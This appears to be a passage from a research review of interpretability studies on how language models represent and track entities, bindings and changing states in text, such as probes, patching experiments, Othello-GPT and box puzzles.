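A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies a small transformer trained on strings of brackets such as "([])". To choose the next closing bracket, the model only needs to identify the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes can read this from the activations, along with how deeply the brackets are nested and how far apart two of them are in the nesting. Removing the parts of the activations that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on the model's performance, but blocking its attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse.

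That removal test comes from Elazar and colleagues. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a probe to find the direction that encodes a piece of information, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. Another test pushes the activations along the direction to see if the model's answer changes accordingly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied this test to arithmetic. Linear probes could read the digits that a model carried from one column to the next, but pushing along the probes' directions did not change those digits correctly.

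The gap also appears in larger models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. They split the model's activations into separate features and switched some of them off. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off an equally large set that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and a random set changed 1%. How much a fact that a probe can read affects the output may also depend on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could recover which broader category a concept belongs to in all four models tested. The directions they found clearly influenced the words that Llama 3.1 8B predicted, but often only weakly influenced those that Qwen3 14B predicted.

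If an intervention fails, the model may still use the information, because the probe may have found a direction that correlates with the fact while the model uses a different one.

### Carol in Italy, Samuel in Japan

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) made the most detailed attempt to recover the facts of a text from a model's activations, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. In one, Carol lives in Italy, likes apples and works as a secretary, and Samuel lives in Japan, likes salmon and works as a cleaner. The researchers try to recover all six facts from the activations of Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, without asking the model anything.

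Feng and colleagues did this in two steps. First, they applied four simple probes to the vector at each token to detect names, countries, foods and jobs. This gave them a list of words but didn't show which ones belonged together. Second, they matched the words using binding vectors, which are components shared by the activations of words describing the same person. For each country, food and job, they picked the name with the most similar component. To check that Tulu also used this component, they swapped it between two names, and the model then assigned each person the other's country.

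The probes learned only from texts in a fixed format, such as "Carol lives in Italy." Feng and colleagues then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the results with asking Tulu directly. They also repeated the tests with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the text. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right:

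| Text | Asking Tulu | Probes | Asking, with the instruction | Probes, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| English stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The 55% for English stories understates the probes' accuracy, because a single mistake means the whole set of six facts counts as wrong. On average, the probes' facts and the true ones overlapped by 90%.

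With the instruction, Tulu rarely got all six facts right, and its answers overlapped with the true facts by only about 50%, but the probes did as well as before. The model still represented Carol as living in Italy. Feng and colleagues also trained Tulu to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. It then never got all six facts right when asked, but the overlap between the probes' facts and the true ones fell only from 78% to 68%.

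A model has to represent the right answer in some way to give its opposite or to avoid it reliably, so these two results are less surprising than they may seem. The third case is more interesting because nobody had asked or trained the model to be wrong. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. When asked about the CEO's gender, the model wrongly answered "male", although its activations connected the CEO with "female". Across 400 such texts, the probes showed considerably less gender bias than the answers did, but they still showed some. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect both how the model represents the people and how it answers questions about them.

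A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't represented what it read. This fits the results from the stories about Mary and her cheeseburger, where probes detected contradictions that barely showed in the same models' ratings.

However, the text states all the facts about Carol and Samuel. Feng and colleagues call what they recover a "latent world state", but in psychologists' terms it is mostly a textbase, since it contains the text's statements and the links between its references. Nobody in these stories moves or picks anything up, and Feng and colleagues leave such changes to future research.

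Even the textbase is fragile. The probes could handle a text that introduces Alice and Bob as friends, then puts "the former" in France and "the latter" in Germany. When the text gave the latter's country first, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Assigning countries at random would give 25%, and matching them to people in order would give 0%, so the activations seem to reflect both the meaning and the order. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Preventing this raised their score to 76%. The method also had trouble telling a second person from a third.

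### Notes in the cache

On this evidence, models store many of the statements in a text and which person or thing each one is about, mostly at the words that make the statements, where the model can retrieve them when processing later tokens. There is much less evidence that models combine these statements into a full, up-to-date picture of the situation while they read. BART and T5 rarely represented a beaker's contents correctly when that required combining several facts, and a single vector in Qwen did not reliably indicate where everything was.

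Language models can keep a running record in other circumstances. For example, models trained on games represent the current state of the board. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from a process with a few hidden states. An ideal observer would update the probability of each hidden state as the sequence went on, and linear probes could read these probabilities from the models' activations more accurately than the controls could explain. Models may track the hidden state but not the location of Mary's football because the hidden state affects which symbols come next throughout the sequence, whereas the football's location matters only if the story returns to it.

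Li, Cao and Cheung raise the related possibility that models keep only a simplified version of the situation, with the details needed for the task. If so, a probe for the complete situation could fail even though the model was tracking everything relevant.

In Anna's case, a probe at the full stop after "hall" would probably recover the coat's location, which the sentence has just stated, but not the letter's.

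## Theory, and models trained on small artificial worlds

If a language model doesn't keep a complete, current picture of a story as it reads, the likely reasons are that a transformer can't compute one in the layers it has, or that training to predict ordinary text does too little to encourage one. Proofs about what transformers can compute address the first reason. Experiments address the second by training transformers on worlds so small that researchers know the correct state at every step.

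### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone shuffles them four times:

1. The cups in places 1 and 3 swap.
2. The last three cups rotate, so that the cup in place 3 goes to place 4, the one in 4 goes to 5, and the one in 5 goes to 3.
3. The cups in places 2 and 4 swap.
4. The cups in places 1 and 5 swap.

The obvious method is to work out the new row after each shuffle. This gives C B A D E, then C B E A D, then C A E B D, and finally D A E B C. Cup D ends up first, although no instruction mentions it by name. Each row depends on the one before, so a hundred shuffles would take a hundred steps, one after another.

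A transformer's layers run in order, and each can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with 80 layers therefore gets 80 rounds of computation before it outputs the next token, however many shuffles the text describes. If each layer handled one shuffle, the model could track at most 80.

A faster method is to combine the shuffles before applying them to any cups. Mathematicians call a rearrangement of this kind a permutation, and one permutation followed by another always amounts to a third. Shuffle 1 sends the cup in place 1 to place 3, and shuffle 2 sends it on to place 4, so together they send it from 1 to 4. A second person could combine shuffles 3 and 4 at the same time, without knowing where any of the cups are. The table shows where each shuffle or combination sends the cup that starts in a given place:

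| From place | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 | 1 then 2 | Shuffle 3 | Shuffle 4 | 3 then 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last column sends A to place 2, B to 4, C to 5 and D to 1, and leaves E in 3, which gives the row D A E B C again. This took two rounds instead of four. Each round doubles the number of shuffles that one combination covers, so eight shuffles take three rounds, a hundred take seven and a thousand take ten.

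Some problems don't need even that many rounds. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch. Whether the light has changed depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, so a model can count all the flips at once and ignore their order. With cups the order matters, since doing shuffle 2 before shuffle 1 would send the first cup to place 3 instead of place 4. A model can still use a shortcut for three cups, keeping one count of swaps and another of rotations, but nobody has found a shortcut for five.

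### What one pass can't do

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers of simple gates, whatever the length of the input, without the number of gates growing too fast. Following five cups through a list of shuffles is among the hardest problems in a class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$, where the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the cups through lists of every length.

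Most complexity theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and Petty and colleagues still list it as an assumption in November 2026. *The Illusion of State* extends the same limit to common state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that appears to carry a state forward from token to token.

The limit matters little for short stories. If a model needed eight layers to combine two stretches of shuffles, 80 layers would allow ten rounds, enough for about a thousand shuffles. The theorem covers only lists that can grow without end, and it applies to the worst cases.

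It also applies only to some kinds of change. Merrill and colleagues point out that the version of the box puzzles that names the objects is not in the hard class. The hard class does include a story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and keep trading coins with one another. It also includes following a chess game when each move gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the game easier to follow.

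In practice, transformers are more limited than the theorem requires. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on three problems, each with 60 possible states, and recorded how many layers a model needed to get more than 90% of its test sequences right. One problem was simple addition. In the other two, the order of the changes mattered, and the transformers needed more layers for longer sequences. A circuit of fixed depth can solve one of those two, so either transformers can't express that solution or training doesn't find it. A recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates a stored state, solved all three problems at any length with one layer.

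Petty and colleagues trained transformers with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables. The transformers learned to handle overwritten values at these lengths, but the best of them remained accurate only up to about ten times the training length. When variables also swapped values, the transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the training lengths. Petty and colleagues link this difference to sensitivity, which they measure by counting the steps at which a change to one variable could still affect the final answer. Overwriting a value makes everything before it irrelevant, but a swap preserves every earlier mistake. They found that many samples of real computer code are highly sensitive by this measure and many others are hardly sensitive at all.

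### Writing it down

The limit applies to a single pass, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. A model that has written "C B A D E" after the first shuffle only has to apply the second shuffle to that row to write the next one. It can follow a hundred shuffles by writing a hundred rows, working out one shuffle at a time. Tang and colleagues cite four theoretical and experimental papers from 2024 and 2025 which found that written reasoning eases the limit on layers in this way but makes the text longer.

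A reasoning model, which writes notes before it answers, can therefore keep its record of the situation in the notes. In that case, a probe that fails at the end of the story, before the model writes its notes, shows only that the record didn't exist yet.

The notes have to be right, though. If a model wrote each row correctly 99.9% of the time and never checked its work, it would get through a thousand rows without an error only about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). This may partly explain why the commercial reasoning models that Petty and colleagues tested still fell to chance accuracy on long lists of swaps.

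### How small transformers follow the shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied which method transformers learn. They trained several small language models, mainly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, on lists of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. After every shuffle, the model had to output the current arrangement. This Pythia has 12 layers, so it couldn't have tracked 100 shuffles by processing one per layer.

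Many of the models learned something close to the method in the table, which computer scientists call an associative scan. Write $a_t$ for shuffle number $t$, and $h_{t,l}$ for what the vector at that position contains after layer $l$. The idealised version is

$$
h_{t,0} = a_t, \qquad h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1},
$$

where the product means doing the first permutation and then the second. If the list doesn't go back far enough, the first factor drops out. After layer 1, the vector at shuffle 4 contains "3 then 4" and the vector at shuffle 2 contains "1 then 2". In layer 2, the position of shuffle 4 attends two places back and joins them, which gives all four. Each further layer doubles the stretch that a vector covers.

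The evidence for this comes from probes and patching. The length of list for which linear probes could read the current arrangement grew roughly exponentially from one layer to the next. In the patching tests, Li and colleagues changed the first shuffle in a list, then restored the original activations for the beginning of the list at one layer to see whether the original answer came back. In early layers, restoring a short stretch was enough. In later layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches, because the effect of the first shuffle had already merged into vectors at later positions in the list. A model working through one shuffle per layer would have shown linear growth in both tests. Li and colleagues caution that the scan would produce these patterns but that another mechanism might too.

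A scan differs somewhat from both incremental updating and assembly on demand. The current arrangement is available after every shuffle, before anyone asks about it, as incremental updating predicts. But the model gets it by combining summaries, each describing what several shuffles do to any starting row, rather than by revising the previous arrangement. So finding an up-to-date situation at every sentence would not prove that a model had revised a stored one.

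The other models learned a shortcut first. Every permutation is either odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or an even number of swaps to produce. Shuffles 1, 3 and 4 are single swaps, so they are odd, while the rotation in shuffle 2 takes two swaps and is even. Three odd shuffles make the final row odd, which rules out half of the 120 ways to arrange five cups without tracking any cup. As with the light switch, the order doesn't matter, so a model can work out whether the final row is odd or even in a few layers. Li and colleagues found attention heads in the early layers of these models that attended to the odd shuffles, and found no such heads in the models that used only the scan. The models that took the shortcut then used a scan to choose among the remaining arrangements.

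Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training lists, then failed abruptly. The ones with the shortcut usually failed at shorter lengths. On lists somewhat beyond that point, these models still got the parity right but gave the wrong arrangement of the cups.

The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Earlier training also mattered. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the plain scan, while those starting from random weights tended to learn the shortcut. Li and colleagues also gave untrained models some practice at predicting artificial documents, made by drawing symbols from a few "topics", and these models always learned the plain scan. Those documents describe no situation, so the models can't have learned the plain scan because of practice in following one. The Pythia result therefore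 doesn't show that ordinary text taught the models something about following changes.

Li and colleagues left open whether models use either method on situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues found no sign that pretrained models combine described changes layer by layer in the box puzzles, where the text usually names each object that moves.

### Othello, taxis and planets

The cup models had to output the arrangement after every shuffle, which is more help than a language model gets. Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, not on board positions.

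In Othello, when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays F5, the disc on E5 turns black, and if White replies with D6, the disc on D5 turns white. The record of the game contains only "F5, D6". The legal next moves depend on the discs' colours, so working them out would help a model predict moves well.

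Othello-GPT represents the board, and Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes can read this representation. Drożdż and Heilbron note that it supports predictions even for boards that no real game could reach, which a model could hardly have memorised. Of the models trained on artificial worlds, Othello-GPT comes closest to having a situation model, because the board it represents changes with every move and the text doesn't mention most of the changes.

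*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 essay, suggests that the model may have no general procedure for turning discs over, only a large collection of rules that each cover some positions. One such rule might be that E5 is probably black if Black has just played F5. Enough of these rules together would produce the right board most of the time, and a probe would read it just as well. Errors would appear in rare positions that none of the rules fit. The essay questions how the model computes the board, not the finding that it has one.

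Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The models predicted routes almost perfectly, but the map they had learned was spatially incoherent. This can happen because predicting typical routes is easier than learning the street map. On a coherent map, two routes to the same corner leave a driver with the same choices of where to go next. A model can predict well on both routes without representing that they lead to the same place, and this failure may go unnoticed until a journey combines them in an unusual way.

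In 2025, another study by Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on the paths of planets had failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Because an orbit is a regular curve, a model can predict a planet's next position by continuing the curve, without learning the force behind it. Kepler likewise described the shape of orbits long before Newton explained it with a force.

These failures differ in kind from losing track of Anna's letter. The streets of New York don't change during a taxi ride, and the law of gravity doesn't change at all. In the psychologists' terms, both are general knowledge, closer to a schema than to a situation model. A model could represent the planet's current position correctly without representing the law of gravity. The two studies do show that near-perfect prediction is weak evidence that a model has the representation one would expect to produce it, and this applies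 to stories as well.

### Counting to twenty-seven

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan of Stanford tested models on an even simpler world. They asked more than a hundred versions of language models how many times a letter appeared in a row such as "a, a, a, a". If a model was reliable on 16 rows of random length, they gave it longer ones until it failed.

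Every model failed on texts far shorter than the longest it could accept, though newer models often got further. The models also failed suddenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted perfectly up to a point and then jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true number was very different. Across all the models, 500 was the most common wrong answer.

The number of layers can't explain this, because circuits of fixed depth can count identical items. The models evidently hadn't learned a general way of counting. How far some of them could count depended on the letter or the separator, which also suggests that they don't have one counter for everything.

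Dai and Fan examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that made its first counting mistake at 27 letters. Below that length, activation along a single direction in the residual stream rose linearly with the count. This linear relationship disappeared when the answers went wrong. Replacing the letters' vectors in the middle layers with vectors from a row of a different length strongly affected the answer. Gemma therefore seems to build up a count as it reads and to use it, within a narrow range. However, the question came before the row of letters, so the model could use it from the start to keep a count. Human readers likewise keep better track of where things are when they expect questions about rooms.

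Versions of the models that reason in writing used several times as many tokens but could count only slightly further, and some did worse. Written steps help only if the model can match each one to a place in the text, which is hard in a row of identical letters because little distinguishes the next letter from the others. The cups don't have this problem, because each shuffle is different. So the result may not contradict the theory that written steps lift the limit, although it seems to.

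Dai and Fan conclude that models lack "open-ended logical generalization" and can't reliably carry out simple learned rules. Counting rows of identical letters is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, since many people would also miscount them without a pencil. Their more useful finding is that a model can count exactly at one length and, at a somewhat greater length, give a number that merely sounds plausible, with no sign of the change in how it words the answer. The same model can thus go from tracking to something like word association within a single task.

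### From small worlds to ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the cup models show that a transformer can represent the current state of a world even when the text doesn't name the things that have changed. But both were trained on tasks where the state mattered at every step. Models trained on ordinary text should therefore be more likely to keep a running record of what matters throughout a story, such as who is speaking, than of where someone left a letter.

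The taxi study is a reason to test models on unusual stories. In most stories, as on the common taxi routes, familiar patterns are enough to predict what comes next, so a model can follow hundreds of stories correctly even if its representation of where things are is incoherent. A story in which the coats change owners twice while the letter stays in a pocket is a better test.

A large model probably has enough layers to work out where Anna's letter is. The inference takes two steps, from the letter to the coat and from the coat to the hall, and a model with dozens of layers has room for both by the full stop. If it hasn't inferred the letter's location by then, the more likely reason is that its training seldom rewarded doing so before someone asked.

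## Interventions that show how a model finds its answer

Probes alone can't show whether a model uses a fact, so researchers also change the model's activations and see whether its answer changes. They began with texts in which nothing moves, because even there the model must bind each thing to its place. Some of the mechanisms they found also operate when things move.

### Alice in Paris, Bob in Bangkok

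Suppose a text says Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. A model asked for Bob's city should answer Bangkok. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only this text connects Bob with Thailand, so that connection has to be in the model's activations. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models form such connections, mainly in LLaMA 30B.

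On their account, the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both words. Write $f$ for the part of a vector that represents the word itself, $b$ for a name's label and $b'$ for a country's:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{\text{Alice}} &= f(\text{Alice}) + b_1, & z_{\text{France}} &= f(\text{France}) + b'_1,\\
z_{\text{Bob}} &= f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, & z_{\text{Thailand}} &= f(\text{Thailand}) + b'_2.
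\end{aligned}
$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his. If that is right, adding $b'_2 - b'_1$ to the vector for France and subtracting it from the one for Thailand should send Alice to Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference by averaging over 500 texts and then made the swap. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text:

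| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors for both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model match each person with the other's city nearly every time. Swapping both sets undid the effect, as expected if the model only compares labels.

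The labels don't depend on the subject matter. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from texts about coloured shapes, and the model still got 71% right, compared with 31% when they used random vectors. They found binding IDs in all the larger Pythia and LLaMA models they tested, but they also describe one question-answering task that models solve differently.

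A model can connect the right words with each other just by matching labels. Psychologists call the resulting representation a textbase, and the model needs little more for a text in which nobody moves.

### One pot, four groups of heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that do this kind of work in Llama 7B. They used the box puzzles with every change taken out. In a shortened version, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the model has to continue "Box Y contains the". The pot reaches the answer in four steps:

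1. At the "Y" in the opening list, one group of heads attends to the other words in the same phrase. What these heads contribute is the least certain part of the account.
2. At the "Y" in the question, a second group attends to the earlier "Y" and picks up the object's place in the list, which is second.
3. At the final "the", a third group copies this place in the list from the "Y" just before it.
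4. Also at "the", a fourth group uses the place in the list to attend to the word "pot", and makes "pot" the likeliest next word.

Until the last step, the heads pass along a place in the list, not the pot. Prakash and colleagues showed this with a second text, in which Boxes A, B and C hold a book, a cup and a computer, and the question is about Box C. They copied the output of the heads that carry the place in the list from a run on this text into a run on the first text, where the question was about Box X. The model answered "cross", which is wrong for both questions but is third in the first list, as the computer is in the second.

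The circuit consists of 72 heads. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output, the model still got 66% of the puzzles right, the same share as the intact model. When they kept a random set of 72 heads instead, the model got almost none right. A version of the model trained further on arithmetic scored 82% and relied mostly on the same heads. Copying the fourth group's output from that version into the original model raised the original's score to the same level, so the extra training had improved a mechanism that was already there.

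Feng and Steinhardt found that the model's answers hardly changed when they altered its information about where the names and countries stood in the text. Although this seems to conflict with Prakash and colleagues' result, both make sense if the model numbers the pairs while reading and uses those numbers afterwards.

### Beer, coffee and who saw what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in short stories about what people know. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds.

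They call the pattern a lookback. While reading, the model stores content, the payload, with an address. Later it forms a pointer that matches the address, and attention uses the match to bring the payload forward. Answering a question about Carla's container takes two lookbacks in a row. The first goes from Carla and her container to a number that means "the second drink", and the second goes from that number to the word "coffee".

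Patching shows the two stages separately. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. In Llama 3 70B, they copied the vector at the last token before the answer from a run on this story into a run on the original. After layer 56, the copied vector made the model answer "tea", so by then it contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers the vector specified only that the answer was the first drink, which in the original story is beer.

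Some of the stories add a sentence about whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer to a question about what he believes is in her container is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story in which he can see her and copied them into one in which he can't. Copying only the activations for the sentence about what Bob can see changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, while copying only those for the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were copied, as expected if a pointer in the question has to match an address in the earlier sentence. The model therefore brings in the information about what Bob could see when it processes the question.

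Prakash and colleagues suggest why training would produce lookbacks. A model processes a text without knowing what will follow, so it would have to work out a great many answers to prepare for every possible question. Storing facts with addresses takes less computation. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after finding lookbacks and didn't test it.

### When the list gets longer

Going by a place in the list works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that it becomes unreliable in longer lists, and that models then rely on two other methods as well. They separated the three with pairs of texts like these:

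- In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They copied the vector at the last token from a run on the second text into a run on the first, just before the layers where the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what the vector contains:

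| Method | What the vector contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

A transformer needs the third method to answer a question like "Who loves pie?", even though the method looks redundant. Information can't pass from a later token to an earlier one, so the vector at "Pete" can't contain anything about pie. The model has to find "Pete" through a pointer that it formed at a later token.

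In lists of 20 items, the positional method controlled the answer for items near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers were neighbours of the item it pointed to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that combines the three methods and compared its predictions with the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B gave each candidate after patching. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95. The positional method alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all candidates as equally likely. The researchers saw the same mixture of methods in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

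With 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the items, almost no positional information was left for the first half of the list, except for the first item. This may be one reason models overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

### One vector and seven boxes

None of these puzzles involves moving an object. Tang and colleagues put changes to the boxes' contents back into the puzzles and tested how much a model has worked out before it reads the question. In one puzzle, an apple is in Box 0, a peach is in Box 1, a clock and a jar are in Box 2, and each of the other four boxes has one object. Somebody then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to continue "Box 1 contains the", and the full answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

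Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the vector at the final "the". The first set was trained to predict the location of every object, the second only whether each object was in the box in question, and the third whether the text had mentioned each object. They scored the first two sets only on objects in the story, because "not present" was an easy correct answer for the others.

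In CodeLlama 13B, the whole-world probes scored below 0.3 at every layer, where chance is about 0.12. The probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5, and the mention probes also did well. The vector at the end of this puzzle therefore shows which objects were mentioned and, fairly well, which of them are in Box 1, but not where the clock or the television is. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

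The 0.9 figure overstates how well the second set of probes did, because most objects in a story are not in the queried box, so "no" is usually right. These probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there. That is still far more than the whole-world probes recovered about the other boxes.

After it reaches the question, the model seems to draw on all the relevant sentences at once rather than apply the changes one at a time in successive layers. Box 1 first holds a peach, then a peach and a watch, and finally the apple too. If the layers went through these stages in order, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such order, even when they used only puzzles the model had solved.

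The small transformers, by contrast, learned to combine shuffles layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference arises because their puzzles name each object that moves, so a model can often find the answer without working through the changes in order.

### Putting in and taking out

Models handle an object that someone puts into a box much as they handle one that was there from the start. Tang and colleagues traced both cases in CodeLlama and found the same four groups of heads as in Llama 7B. The groups active at the end of the question used many of the same heads in both cases and passed along the place in the list in the same form. The groups active at the box numbers used mostly different heads, although at least one of these two groups did the same job in both cases.

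In puzzles with a single "put", the first object CodeLlama named was right 91% of the time, but it listed the box's full contents correctly only about 19% of the time. It usually named either the original objects or the new one, and rarely both. A situation model of Box 1 would contain all the objects together, but a model that retrieves them separately can easily miss some.

Removal has to be handled differently, because the model must avoid naming an object that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared puzzles with and without a sentence that removes an object. The sentence lowered the object's rank among the possible next words, as it should. But the rank also fell, though by less, when the sentence removed the object from a box that the question wasn't about.

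According to Tang and colleagues, when the model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it tags the jar as removed, which makes it less likely to name the jar later. Probes could detect the tag at both the word "jar" and the number "2". Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at "2" made no difference. The activations at the number record which box lost the jar, but the model doesn't seem to use this information, and it treats the jar as gone from every box.

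The shortcut causes no errors in the standard puzzles because each has only one jar. When an object moves, the model combines the two operations by marking the object's word and newly binding the object to the box it goes into.

### Three puzzles where the tag misleads

If removal works through a mark on the object, models should fail on puzzles where that mark gives the wrong answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 puzzles of each of three types:

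- **The wrong box.** A hat is in Box 3. The text removes the hat from Box 0, where it never was. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Two pills.** There is a pill in Box 0, and a jar and a pill in Box 3. The text removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain both the jar and the pill.
- **Put back.** An apple is in Box 0 and a peach in Box 1. The text removes the peach and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the apple and the peach.

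The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how many of these errors Tang and colleagues corrected by erasing the mark at the layer where that worked best.

| Puzzle | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Corrected, 13B | Corrected, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two pills | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two-pill puzzle is the best evidence. Nothing in it is ambiguous, the larger model still fails more than a quarter of the time, and erasing the mark corrects about three quarters of the errors in both models. The wrong-box puzzle is less clear, because a person who reads that someone took the hat out of Box 0, when it was in Box 3, might well assume the writer meant Box 3.

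In the third puzzle, the prediction holds for CodeLlama but not for Llama 3.1 70B, which almost always correctly answers that the peach is back. The 50% in that row is based on only a handful of errors. Even in CodeLlama, erasing the mark seldom helped, probably because the model also has to determine that the "put" came after the "remove". The larger model evidently can do this, but the account of the tag doesn't explain how.

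The account predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for, which is unusually strong support for a claim about what happens inside a model. The mistakes also show a practical drawback of assembling answers on demand. A model that had updated Box 3 sentence by sentence should have left the pill in that box when someone emptied Box 0.

### Swapping the rabbit and the sock

If naming the objects is what keeps a model from updating, a change that doesn't name them should force it to update. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested such a change in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. They tell the model that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then swap the items in Boxes S and R, without naming them again, and ask what is in Box R.

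A model that updates its picture of the situation would put the sock in Box R as soon as it had read about the swap. Oh and Demberg contrast this with a method that leaves the original bindings alone. Number the pairs 0, 1 and 2. The sentence about the swap yields a rule for reading them:

$$
\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2.
$$

Box R has the number 0. When the question mentions Box R, the model applies the rule to get 1, then retrieves the object numbered 1, the sock. It answers correctly without ever representing Box R as containing the sock.

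Their patching experiments suggest that Gemma 2 9B uses the second method. In the later layers, the object's identity moved directly from the word "sock" in the opening list to the answer. It didn't pass through a later mention of Box R, which it would have done if the model had stored the sock there after the swap. Information about the two boxes mattered mainly from the swap onwards.

They also copied in the activations at the full stop after the swap from a run on a different puzzle. If the model updated incrementally, this should have changed its answers about all three boxes. It affected only the answer about the box in the original question, and the effect was weaker than that of copying the vector just before the answer. The weaker effect proves little, because the model has nearly settled on a word by the time it reaches that later vector. The fact that only one box was affected is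 more informative, since it suggests that the full stop carries something about the swap but not a new arrangement of the boxes.

Gemma can usually pick the right object using only a small set of its attention heads. With 38 of its 672 heads active and the rest set to their averages, the model picked the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% when intact and 34% for random sets of heads. With three objects to choose from, 34% is about what guessing would give.

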